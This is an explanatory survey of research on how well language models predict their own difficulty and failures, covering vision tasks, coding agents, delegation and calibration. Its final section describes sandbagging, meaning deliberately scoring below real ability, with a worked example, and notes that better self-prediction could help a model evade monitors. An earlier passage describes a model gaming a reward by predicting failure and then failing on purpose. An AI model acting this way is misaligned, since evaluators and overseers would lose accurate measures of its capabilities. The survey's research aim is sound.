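The idea that models get their sense of difficulty from human text is an inference, because nobody seems to have published the most direct tests, such as deleting the competition's name from a problem or collecting ratings from the same model before and after post-training. The inference is based on three observations. AI systems rated 100 ÷ ½ as very easy, although most of the Indonesian students got it wrong. Adding an irrelevant passage to economics problems made them harder for models but barely changed the models' ratings. A coding model with half a billion parameters encoded the human difficulty of contest problems nearly as well as a model with 72 billion. Wording could explain part of the last result, since word counts alone predict the difficulty of those problems well.

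Even if models get their sense of difficulty from text, they don't simply recall published labels. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) had GPT-4o label 1,825 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site that marks each problem Easy, Medium or Hard. GPT-4o often called the Hard problems Easy, although the site's labels are public. A small statistical model did much better, but it also used each problem's acceptance rate, which reflects how often people's solutions pass. GPT-4o also labelled nearly all the Hard problems it wrote itself as Medium, so its standard for "hard" wasn't stable.

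The closest attempt to trace such statements to training data is a study of the confidence models state after answering, *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026). It used open models whose training text is public. For each answer, the researchers retrieved ten training documents resembling the question and answer, and ten resembling the request for a confidence score. They then estimated each document's influence by comparing two gradients, which show how the model would change if trained on the document and if trained on its own confidence statement. Documents about confidence had more influence than documents about the subject in OLMo2-13B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, but less in the smaller OLMo2-7B.

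Xia, Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the larger model may imitate the language of certainty, but any such tendency is slight. Their ratios imply that documents about confidence won about 56% of the comparisons in the larger model and 41% in the smaller one. The ratios also barely changed when the researchers left the stated number out of the calculation, so the method reveals little about why a model gives 0.9 for one answer and 0.6 for another.

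Evidence on post-training comes mostly from probes. Lugoloobi and Russell compared general Qwen2.5 models with versions given further specialised training. For programming problems, the correlation between probe predictions and human difficulty rose by 0.03 to 0.04 in three 7-billion-parameter models and fell by 0.05 to 0.06 in most of the 32-billion-parameter ones. The models evidently had most of the information about human difficulty before the specialised training, but the comparison doesn't show whether their stated ratings would also change so little.

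### Errors that human standards wouldn't produce

Some models misjudge their abilities in ways that don't seem to come from human standards of difficulty. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested 27 open and 6 commercial models that take images as well as text, using 12,855 questions of 13 kinds, such as counting objects, reading text and visual mathematics. For each kind of question, a model saw a one-sentence description and two examples. Before attempting any questions, it predicted what percentage of 100 new ones of that kind it would get right.

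The 26 open models that gave usable predictions had an average predicted accuracy of 84% and an actual accuracy of 72%. The strongest commercial models underestimated their accuracy, with Claude Sonnet 5.5's predictions 18 percentage points too low.

The models' predictions also barely reflected which kinds were hard, even though the open models tended to do badly on the same kinds. Kim and Moon compared kinds in pairs, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy. The open models' predictions identified the harder kind in 52% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking the kinds by the other open models' average accuracy identified it in 94%.

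Kim and Moon used a fixed rule to select GLM-4.6V-Flash as a typical open model. It predicted that it would get 88% of college-level questions right and 80% of questions about where objects are relative to each other, but it got 57% and 88%. Most people would find the college-level questions much harder, so a prediction based on human difficulty would have ranked the two correctly. The open models also underestimated how much crowded pictures would lower their accuracy. Of the 27, 22 predicted nearly the same accuracy for counting 21 to 50 objects as for counting one to three, although people also find the larger number harder.

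Text about earlier models could explain the first mistake. Much has been written about vision-language models that do well on knowledge but poorly on visual perception, including the 2024 paper *Vision language models are blind*, which Kim and Moon cite. A model that learned this description would predict that it will do well on college-level knowledge and badly on spatial relations. Blandfort and Pawar likewise infer that models' descriptions of their own behavior come from text about AI assistants.

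The models seem to share the same errors. When asked which of two kinds of task they would do better on, the open models chose correctly in only 42% of cases. In each of the ten pairs with the largest gaps, more models chose the wrong kind than the right one, which would be unlikely if their errors were random. But nobody has traced the shared belief to any text, and the models' optimism about crowded pictures doesn't fit a reputation for being poor at vision.

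Each model's particular strengths and weaknesses accounted for 20% of the variation in accuracy, and most of that was real rather than noise. To test whether the predictions reflected these strengths and weaknesses, Kim and Moon correlated them with accuracy while controlling for the other models' average accuracy. The partial correlation was 0.12, compared with −0.01 when they replaced a model's predictions with those that other models had made about themselves. The 95% interval for the difference just includes zero, so this is at most weak evidence of self-knowledge.

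### Training on the model's own accuracy or another model's

Kim and Moon then trained three models to predict their own accuracy. They split the questions into 31 narrower kinds and added 109 image conditions, such as levels of blur or resolution. They trained each model on about 1,600 examples, in which it had to either give a percentage or choose between two kinds. To test a kind, they used a version of the model trained without any examples from the same broad category.

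As a control, they trained each model in the same way on the accuracy of another model. The other model had similar overall accuracy, but its strengths and weaknesses were as different as possible from those of the model being trained. If a model can learn about itself in particular, it should learn more from its own results than from the other model's. The table shows the results on new kinds of task.

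| Model | Trained on | Predicted minus actual accuracy, in points | Correct choices between two kinds | Partial correlation with its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Nothing | +15.6 | 48% | 0.08 |
| | Its own accuracy | +2.3 | 53% | −0.49 |
| | GLM-4.6V-Flash's accuracy | −7.5 | 61% | −0.31 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Nothing | +12.8 | 57% | 0.12 |
| | Its own accuracy | −0.9 | 48% | −0.11 |
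| | GLM-4.6V-Flash's accuracy | −9.1 | 63% | −0.11 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Nothing | +14.8 | 50% | −0.01 |
| | Its own accuracy | +0.2 | 68% | 0.36 |
| | Gemma-4-26B-A4B's accuracy | +7.6 | 52% | 0.40 |

Each model learned its overall level of accuracy when trained on its own accuracy, and this carried over to new kinds of task. Training on another model's accuracy moved the predictions towards that model's level instead. Qwen and Gemma began to underestimate their own accuracy after training on a weaker model's, and GLM continued to overestimate its own after training on a stronger model's.

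The models did not learn their particular weaknesses in the same way. Two of the three chose better between kinds after learning from another model's results than after learning from their own. Only GLM's partial correlation rose, but it rose just as much when GLM learned from a model that tends to be strong where GLM is weak, so GLM's own results can't be the reason.

Training taught the models something about which kinds of questions are hard. Kim and Moon also used the stated percentages to decide which questions to hand to a stronger system. They scored the resulting order on a scale where random order gets 0 and the best order gets 1. Training on their own accuracy raised the three models' average score from 0.10 to 0.59. Training on another model's accuracy raised it to 0.49, and using other models' average accuracy in place of the stated percentages gave 0.84. Most of the gain therefore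 came from learning what is hard for models in general.

Each version may have failed to learn what its particular weaknesses are partly because it learned from only 21 to 25 kinds of task. Learning that it is bad at reading charts gives a model little basis for predicting how well it judges depth.

Once a model started solving questions, the probabilities it gave to its answers did contain information about its own weaknesses. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it which answers were right, and averaged these probabilities. After the same control for shared difficulty, the average had a partial correlation of 0.26 with the model's accuracy, compared with −0.01 for other models' probabilities. The confidence that models stated after answering reached only 0.13. A linear probe on the activations before solving also revealed little. Finding where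 a model is weak may therefore require having it attempt a few questions and then using its answer probabilities, because its stated confidence mostly leaves out this information.

### Training language models to predict single answers

Predicting success on one question may be easier than predicting accuracy on a type of task, because the model can react to the specific question. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering, the probability they would give to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. Before training, the models' stated predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with that probability. After training, predictions read from a trained probe had a correlation of 0.73 on questions from topics left out of training. Part of the gain may come from using a probe instead of the models'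 stated predictions.

Yax and colleagues found that the trained predictions often followed something other than accuracy. They call it output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88, so a prediction of accuracy that follows consistency will be much too high.

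On medical questions, the trained predictions of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medical or scientific questions, their predictions again followed consistency. Yax and colleagues conclude that a model learns its accuracy on familiar questions much as an outside observer would, and relies on its own uncertainty for other questions.

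A prediction based on consistency is partly self-referential because it uses the model's own uncertainty rather than people's results. However, it misses errors the model makes confidently. The study also doesn't control for other models' results.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) include such a control in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. Their main method, reinforcement learning, rewarded decisions that matched the model's results on five earlier attempts. They scored decisions with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "solve" and "delegate", which equals 1 when every decision is right.

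Much of the gain from training carried over to new subjects. On mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.53 untrained, 0.80 after training on mathematics and 0.79 after training only on science. Transfer from mathematics to science was weaker for Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.51 on science after training on mathematics and 0.64 after training on science. On programming problems, which neither model had trained on, the best scores rose from 0.36 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.41 to 0.63 for Qwen3-4B.

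The programming baselines are low because the untrained models chose to solve everything. Delegating the same share of problems as the trained models, but at random, would score about 0.46 or 0.47, so roughly a third of the gain comes from delegating at all and the rest from choosing the right problems. In mathematics, a model can also raise its score just by telling an easy collection of problems from a hard one. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the decisions within each collection, the scores fell by only 3 to 10 percentage points.

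Each Qwen model attempted each programming problem 32 times, as did OLMoE, a model from a different developer. The Qwen models' decisions had a partial correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success rates, controlling for OLMoE's, and of 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's success rate, controlling for their own. This is better evidence of self-reference than most untrained ratings provide. But one outside model is a weak control, and a second Qwen model of similar size would be a stricter one.

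In another experiment, Qwen3-4B became less willing to attempt competition problems as their annotated difficulty rose, from 90.7% of the easiest group to 5.8% of the hardest. This trend would appear whether the model's ratings were based on human standards or on its own failures.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used invented facts to try to rule out the possibility that models borrow their sense of difficulty from humans. They trained models to say whether they knew the answers to trivia questions, in a separate conversation from the one in which they answered. For Qwen2.5-3B, the published figures imply that the model said it knew the answers to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong before training, and 71% and 31% afterwards.

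They also taught a model fictional facts before this training, and the training made it better at recognising which of those facts it knew. An invented fact has no reputation for difficulty, and other models' failures don't show whether this model has learned it. The wording of a question could still make some facts easier to recall, but it is hard to explain this result as the model copying judgments of difficulty from human text. The gains also extended to other datasets and languages.

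Training transfers less reliably between ways of asking. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state confidence alongside their answers. For GPT-4.1 mini, AUROC rose by 0.17 on average in the subjects used for training, and both models improved less in medicine and law. Training a model to rate single questions didn't reliably help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, or the reverse. Training on both tasks produced broader gains. A model that improves on one kind of self-assessment may therefore have learned to answer that kind of request without gaining a general sense of its own limits.

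### Training can change the failures it is meant to predict

If training changes what a model can do, predictions learned from its old record will describe its earlier ability. Yang and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained models only to reproduce the correct "solve" or "delegate" label. Qwen3-1.7B kept only 10.5% of its original performance on mathematics. On science, Qwen3-4B's decisions increasingly matched the old labels as its actual ability declined.

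They therefore retested every trained model and scored its decisions against the new results. Reinforcement learning avoided most of the damage: average performance was 101% of the original on mathematics and 102% on science. Gains on some problems can offset losses on others in an average, so they also compared individual problems. The label changed on 4.5% of them, compared with the 5.4% expected from retesting an unchanged model.

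A model can also make its predictions come true by changing its behaviour. If the reward depends only on whether the prediction matches the result, a model can earn the full reward by saying it doesn't know any of the answers and then getting every question wrong. To prevent this, Park, Meyerson and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and one for an accurate prediction, so a model that predicts failure and then fails on purpose earns only one of the two possible points. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy still rose from 36% to 51% during training, so its old record would have understated its new ability.

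Keeping the predictor separate from the solver avoids the problem. Yax and colleagues did this by adding weights that only the predictor uses, so the original model still answers as before. Separate predictors may be less accurate, though. In the mathematics tests by Yang and colleagues, they scored 0.62 to 0.73, against 0.84 to 0.85 for models that had learned to both predict and solve with the same weights.

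Blandfort and Pawar found that such training brought only narrow gains. They describe it as a fixed-point problem, because the predictions have to describe the model as it is after being trained on them. Developers could measure the trained model and train it again on the new results, but that would work only if each round changed its behaviour less than the last.

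## When can a model's judgement of difficulty be relied on?

A wrong difficulty rating does harm only when someone acts on it, and the harm depends on what success and failure are worth. Suppose a success gains 1 and a failure loses 3. If the chance of success is p, an attempt gains p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. If the model's estimate is 90%, the expected gain appears to be 0.6, but if the true chance is 50%, an attempt loses 1 on average.

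People solve one of the two invented tasks 30% of the time, and the model solves it 95% of the time. People solve the other 98% of the time, and the model 40%. A model that mistakes human solve rates for its own chances will decline the first task, giving up a gain of 0.8, and attempt the second, which looks worth 0.92 but is worth −1.4. A model that goes by other models' results will also wrongly attempt the second task if those models usually solve it.

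How much a model loses through needless caution depends on the penalty for failure. GPT-5.6 Sol solves 72.5% of the 43 Dutch word puzzles that all three people missed. Rating difficulty by human standards would lead it to decline all of them. If a solved puzzle earns 1 point and a failure loses 3, each attempt is worth −0.1 points on average, so declining them all is about right. If a failure loses only 1 point, each attempt is worth 0.45 points on average, and declining them all gives up about 19 points.

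Ratings can also be too optimistic overall, even when they put the tasks in the right order. Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual one. A user with a record of past results can correct for it, for instance by treating a stated 90% as 60%. A low AUROC means the ratings put the tasks in the wrong order, which this kind of correction can't fix.

### Success predicted before the attempt

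In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Before attempting each task, a model estimated its chance of solving it in a single attempt. The researchers told the models not to solve the task yet and warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. They also switched off reasoning in the models that had it, because those models could otherwise have solved the task before giving an estimate.

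Every model overestimated its success rate. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, while the Llama and GPT models showed no trend. Most models were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models ranked tasks better, but most Claude models still did worse than several Llama and GPT models. A less overconfident model is therefore not necessarily better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

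The experiment doesn't show whether the forecasts followed what was difficult for the model itself, for other models or for humans, because it had no human solve rates and didn't control for other models' failures. The models shared many failures. When Barkan and colleagues built their next experiment, they found 271 tasks that all the models solved and 193 that all of them failed, together 41% of the set.

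### Choices after failure

The second experiment used only those 464 tasks. Each model received nine work contract offers in a row, each for one task, and could accept or decline. Correct code earned $1 and incorrect code cost $1. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 sequences, one for every possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

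Half of the contracts were solvable, so a model that accepted everything would break even, and one that accepted only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The average profit is half the difference between the share of solvable contracts a model accepts and the share of unsolvable ones it accepts. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones therefore earns an average of 20 cents.

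Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to be more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract. Its profits rose, although it had not become any better at ranking tasks. Declining contracts at random would have left its profit at zero, so it must have been able to predict to some extent from the start which contracts it would fail, but used those predictions only after losing money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved considerably, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

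No model's predictions became realistic. At the ninth contract, all of the models still predicted success more than half the time, even though the prompt described accepting a contract and then failing it as a sign of overconfidence.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices were consistent with their stated chances of success. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a confidence threshold above which a model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. Nearly all choices fitted such a threshold. They conclude that the models decide almost rationally, given their estimates, and lose money because the estimates are too high. One weakness of this argument is that each model wrote its estimate and then its decision in the same short reply, so the decision may have followed from the number it had just written.

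The thresholds were also higher than needed to maximize average profit. Barkan and colleagues call this risk aversion, but a model that had learned to treat its own high estimates as too high would behave the same way.

The contracts can't test whether a model knows its particular weaknesses, because the original models either all solved or all failed each task. Any of those models could have forecast its own results almost perfectly by copying another model's results. The experiment does show that the models often failed to recognise even the difficulty they shared.

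### Estimates during and after longer work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents judge their chances of success better once they have started work. They used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a reported problem in a software project. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) per task, and they estimated their chances again after each call.

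All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early on and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence on tasks they went on to fail gradually caught up. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better after submitting their work than after the first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

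In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. One agent wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code), and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent made its estimate either before the work began, from the task and the existing code, or afterwards, by reviewing the patch. For some reviews, the prompt included an instruction to search for bugs first. The table shows overconfidence in percentage points.

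| Model and actual success rate | Timing of the estimate | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | +35 | 0.62 |
| | Reviewing the patch | +39 | 0.58 |
| | Searching for bugs | +26 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | +77 | 0.53 |
| | Reviewing the patch | +55 | 0.51 |
| | Searching for bugs | +40 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | +37 | 0.64 |
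| | Reviewing the patch | +34 | 0.55 |
| | Searching for bugs | +20 | 0.64 |

When Gemini reviewed its finished patches, it predicted that 77% would work, but only 22% did. If accepting a good patch gains 1 point and accepting a bad one loses 3, Gemini's prediction implies an average gain of 0.08 points per accepted patch, but the actual result is an average loss of 2.1. Before Gemini began work, its estimates averaged 99%, so they could hardly distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

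All three models' estimates had a higher AUROC before the work than when reviewing the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting that it couldn't look up. After seeing a neat patch, the reviewer gave 82%, but the patch failed. With only 100 tasks, none of the three differences is statistically significant, and GPT's AUROC of 0.62 could be from 0.50 to 0.75.

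Searching for bugs lowered the estimates for both good and bad patches, so a lower estimate doesn't by itself show that a model can tell them apart. GPT lowered its estimates by about the same amount for both (11 and 12 points). Claude lowered its estimates by 16 points for bad patches and 8 for good ones, and Gemini by 18 and 5. This suggests that Claude and Gemini found some real faults, although the differences could also be due to chance.

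For GPT, adjusting the ordinary review estimates to fit past results reduced the typical gap between predicted and actual success to 1 point, compared with 30 for the bug search. But stating 35% for every patch would also bring the gap close to zero. A manager could use such a forecast to estimate how many patches will fail, but not to decide which ones to inspect.

Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates partway through the work, and the models became less confident as it went on. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell about as much on tasks that Claude solved as on tasks it failed, and the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. The Sonnet models in the earlier study had become more confident, perhaps because they were estimating their own progress, whereas in this study a separate agent was reading another agent's unfinished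 work. A change in confidence did not reliably predict the outcome in either study.

Asking several models doesn't necessarily help. Before starting the tasks, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Models can also be overconfident about each other's work. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both overconfident about their own patches and each other's. Both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

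Overconfidence is easier to correct when it stays about the same from one set of tasks to another. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, overestimated its success by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, overestimated by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark by nearly as much as their success fell. Subtracting each model's error on the first benchmark from its forecasts on the second would therefore have left its average forecast only 2 or 3 points off, even for the worst forecasters. This correction would not have changed how a model ranked individual tasks.

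### Past results and demand rubrics

A user can estimate how hard a task will be for a model without asking it. The simplest way is to look at the model's measured accuracy on similar tasks. A more elaborate way is to work out what the new task demands and compare that with what the model has managed before.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in *Nature*. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one demand at levels from 0 to 5, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or the amount of material to get through. GPT-4o used the rubrics to score 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these questions, its scores agreed well with those of five human raters.

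They then measured 15 models on the same questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it solves half of the questions, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. For example, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions in a set of grade-school problems demand levels 2 and 1 respectively, and the model solves 90.5% of the set. It solves 13.3% of a set of hard olympiad problems that demand about level 4 or 5.

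Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model to predict its results on single questions, using the 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The average AUROC was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that the drop from new tasks to new benchmarks was larger for reasoning models, whose AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11.

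These scales are based on human difficulty. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can solve a question at level 2, and one in 1,000 at level 4. The predictions can still be good because the model's own results show how far up each scale it gets. A rating based on human difficulty is much more useful when combined with a record of where the particular model fails.

In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, without naming a solver, and used that rating alone to predict the 15 models' results. The average AUROC was 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on new tasks and new benchmarks. The rubrics' advantage over this rating therefore shrinks from 0.11 on familiar tasks to about 0.05 on new benchmarks. GPT-4o's ratings predicted its own results (0.768) about as well as those of Meta's largest Llama model (0.766), so they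 seem to reflect difficulty the two models share.

Zhou and colleagues compare their method with a model's average accuracy, which has an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives every question the same chance. This baseline is too easy to beat, because knowing which benchmark a question comes from already helps predict the result. GPT-4o got 27% of the questions right on a chemistry benchmark and 99% on a test of date arithmetic. If all 20 benchmarks had the same number of questions, predicting each result from GPT-4o's accuracy on that benchmark would give an AUROC of about 0.81. This is below the 0.88 that the rubrics reach for GPT-4o, but above the 0.77 of GPT-4o's own ratings.

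For familiar kinds of work, a simple record of past results is a strong alternative to asking the model. The record can't be used to predict which questions within one kind of task the model will miss, and it doesn't help with kinds of task on which the model hasn't been tested. Rubrics are more useful for those new tasks, but they don't reveal a weakness that none of them describes. For example, a scale for vocabulary or reasoning wouldn't show that a model tends to miss the word "papa". The published ability measurements are also for models such as GPT-4o and o1, and few of the questions were above level 5, so users would need harder questions and new measurements for the models of late 2026.

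### Advice to students

A student choosing exercises or deciding how long to set aside for a problem needs a difficulty rating based on human standards, even if the model would solve the problem instantly. Mistakes also do fairly little harm, since a student who gets a wrong warning loses some time or confidence.

Before relying on a model's ratings, a teacher could compare them with similar students' solve rates on a few dozen past questions, including some that look easy but invite a common misconception, such as questions on dividing by a fraction. If the ratings rank the questions correctly but are too low, as with the strong models that rate most exam questions as easy, the teacher can adjust them upward. If a tutoring program also explains the solution, it needs a separate check of whether the model gets the answer right, because the model may fail a problem that students find easy.

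### Delegation and declining to answer

The decision to give a model a task should depend on that model's chance of success, and human difficulty is a poor substitute for this. Its forecasts should be checked against results from the same model with the same tools, prompt and reasoning budget, because all of these change its failure rate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* argues that an agent's confidence should refer to success on the whole task rather than the current step, since there may be many correct ways to proceed.

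Forecasts matter most near the chance of success at which an attempt becomes profitable. If that chance is 75%, it makes little difference whether a stated 20% is really 10%, because the task isn't worth attempting either way. A company could collect 100 tasks that the model gave about a 90% chance of success and count the successes. If the forecasts are right, the count will usually fall between 84 and 96. A count of 60 would mean that these attempts lose money, since 75 successes are needed to break even.

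The company should also compare the model's forecasts with its past accuracy on each kind of task and with another model's forecasts. If either predicts the results as well as the model's own forecasts do, the company has no reason to rely on the model's self-assessment. Developers who can read the model's activations could also try a probe, although the probe-based router described earlier barely improved on always using medium reasoning.

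A model that declines questions can look reliable but be of little use, because its accuracy on the questions it answers doesn't show how many of the others it would have solved. Testers should make it attempt the declined questions as well, and count how many it could have solved and how many of the questions it chose to answer it got wrong. They should also include reworded questions, since an irrelevant passage made models fail more often without making them rate the questions as harder.

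### Claims about dangerous capabilities

A difficulty rating based on human standards is especially misleading when someone asks whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or help make a weapon. Most people would find these tasks hard, so a model that uses those standards may sincerely answer that it can't do them, even if it can. Underestimating the model is more dangerous here than overestimating it, unlike in ordinary delegation.

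Even an accurate estimate for a single attempt can understate the risk when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model has a 10% chance of success, and an attacker can make 20 independent attempts without being caught, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Evaluators can use the model's own forecast to help choose what to test, but they still need to have the model attempt these tasks, or safe versions of them, many times and with the tools an attacker would have.

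A model can be more dangerous if it is better at predicting its own failures. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict which steps it will fail is more useful to an attacker. Similarly, a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, would be better at acquiring resources or getting around human oversight if it acted only when it was likely to succeed.

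Barkan and colleagues also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its real ability. To hit a chosen score, it has to judge accurately which questions it can answer. Suppose its target is 50 correct answers out of 100, and it estimates that it gets 90% of the questions it tries right, when the true figure is 60%. It will try about 56, answer the rest wrongly on purpose, and end up with about 33. They expect such a shortfall to be large and probably detectable in the models they tested. But an evaluator who doesn't know the target may mistake the result for low ability, unless similar models do much better.

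They conclude that poor self-knowledge limited several of these risks in the models of 2025, but that this could change quickly. Their contract experiment supports the warning, since some models made much better choices after only a few failures. Evaluators also can't assume that newer models are still overconfident, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated its accuracy on questions about images by 18 points. A developer that trains a model to predict its failures more accurately, so that users can rely on it, should therefore also test whether the model has become better at choosing when to attack a system or evade a monitor.
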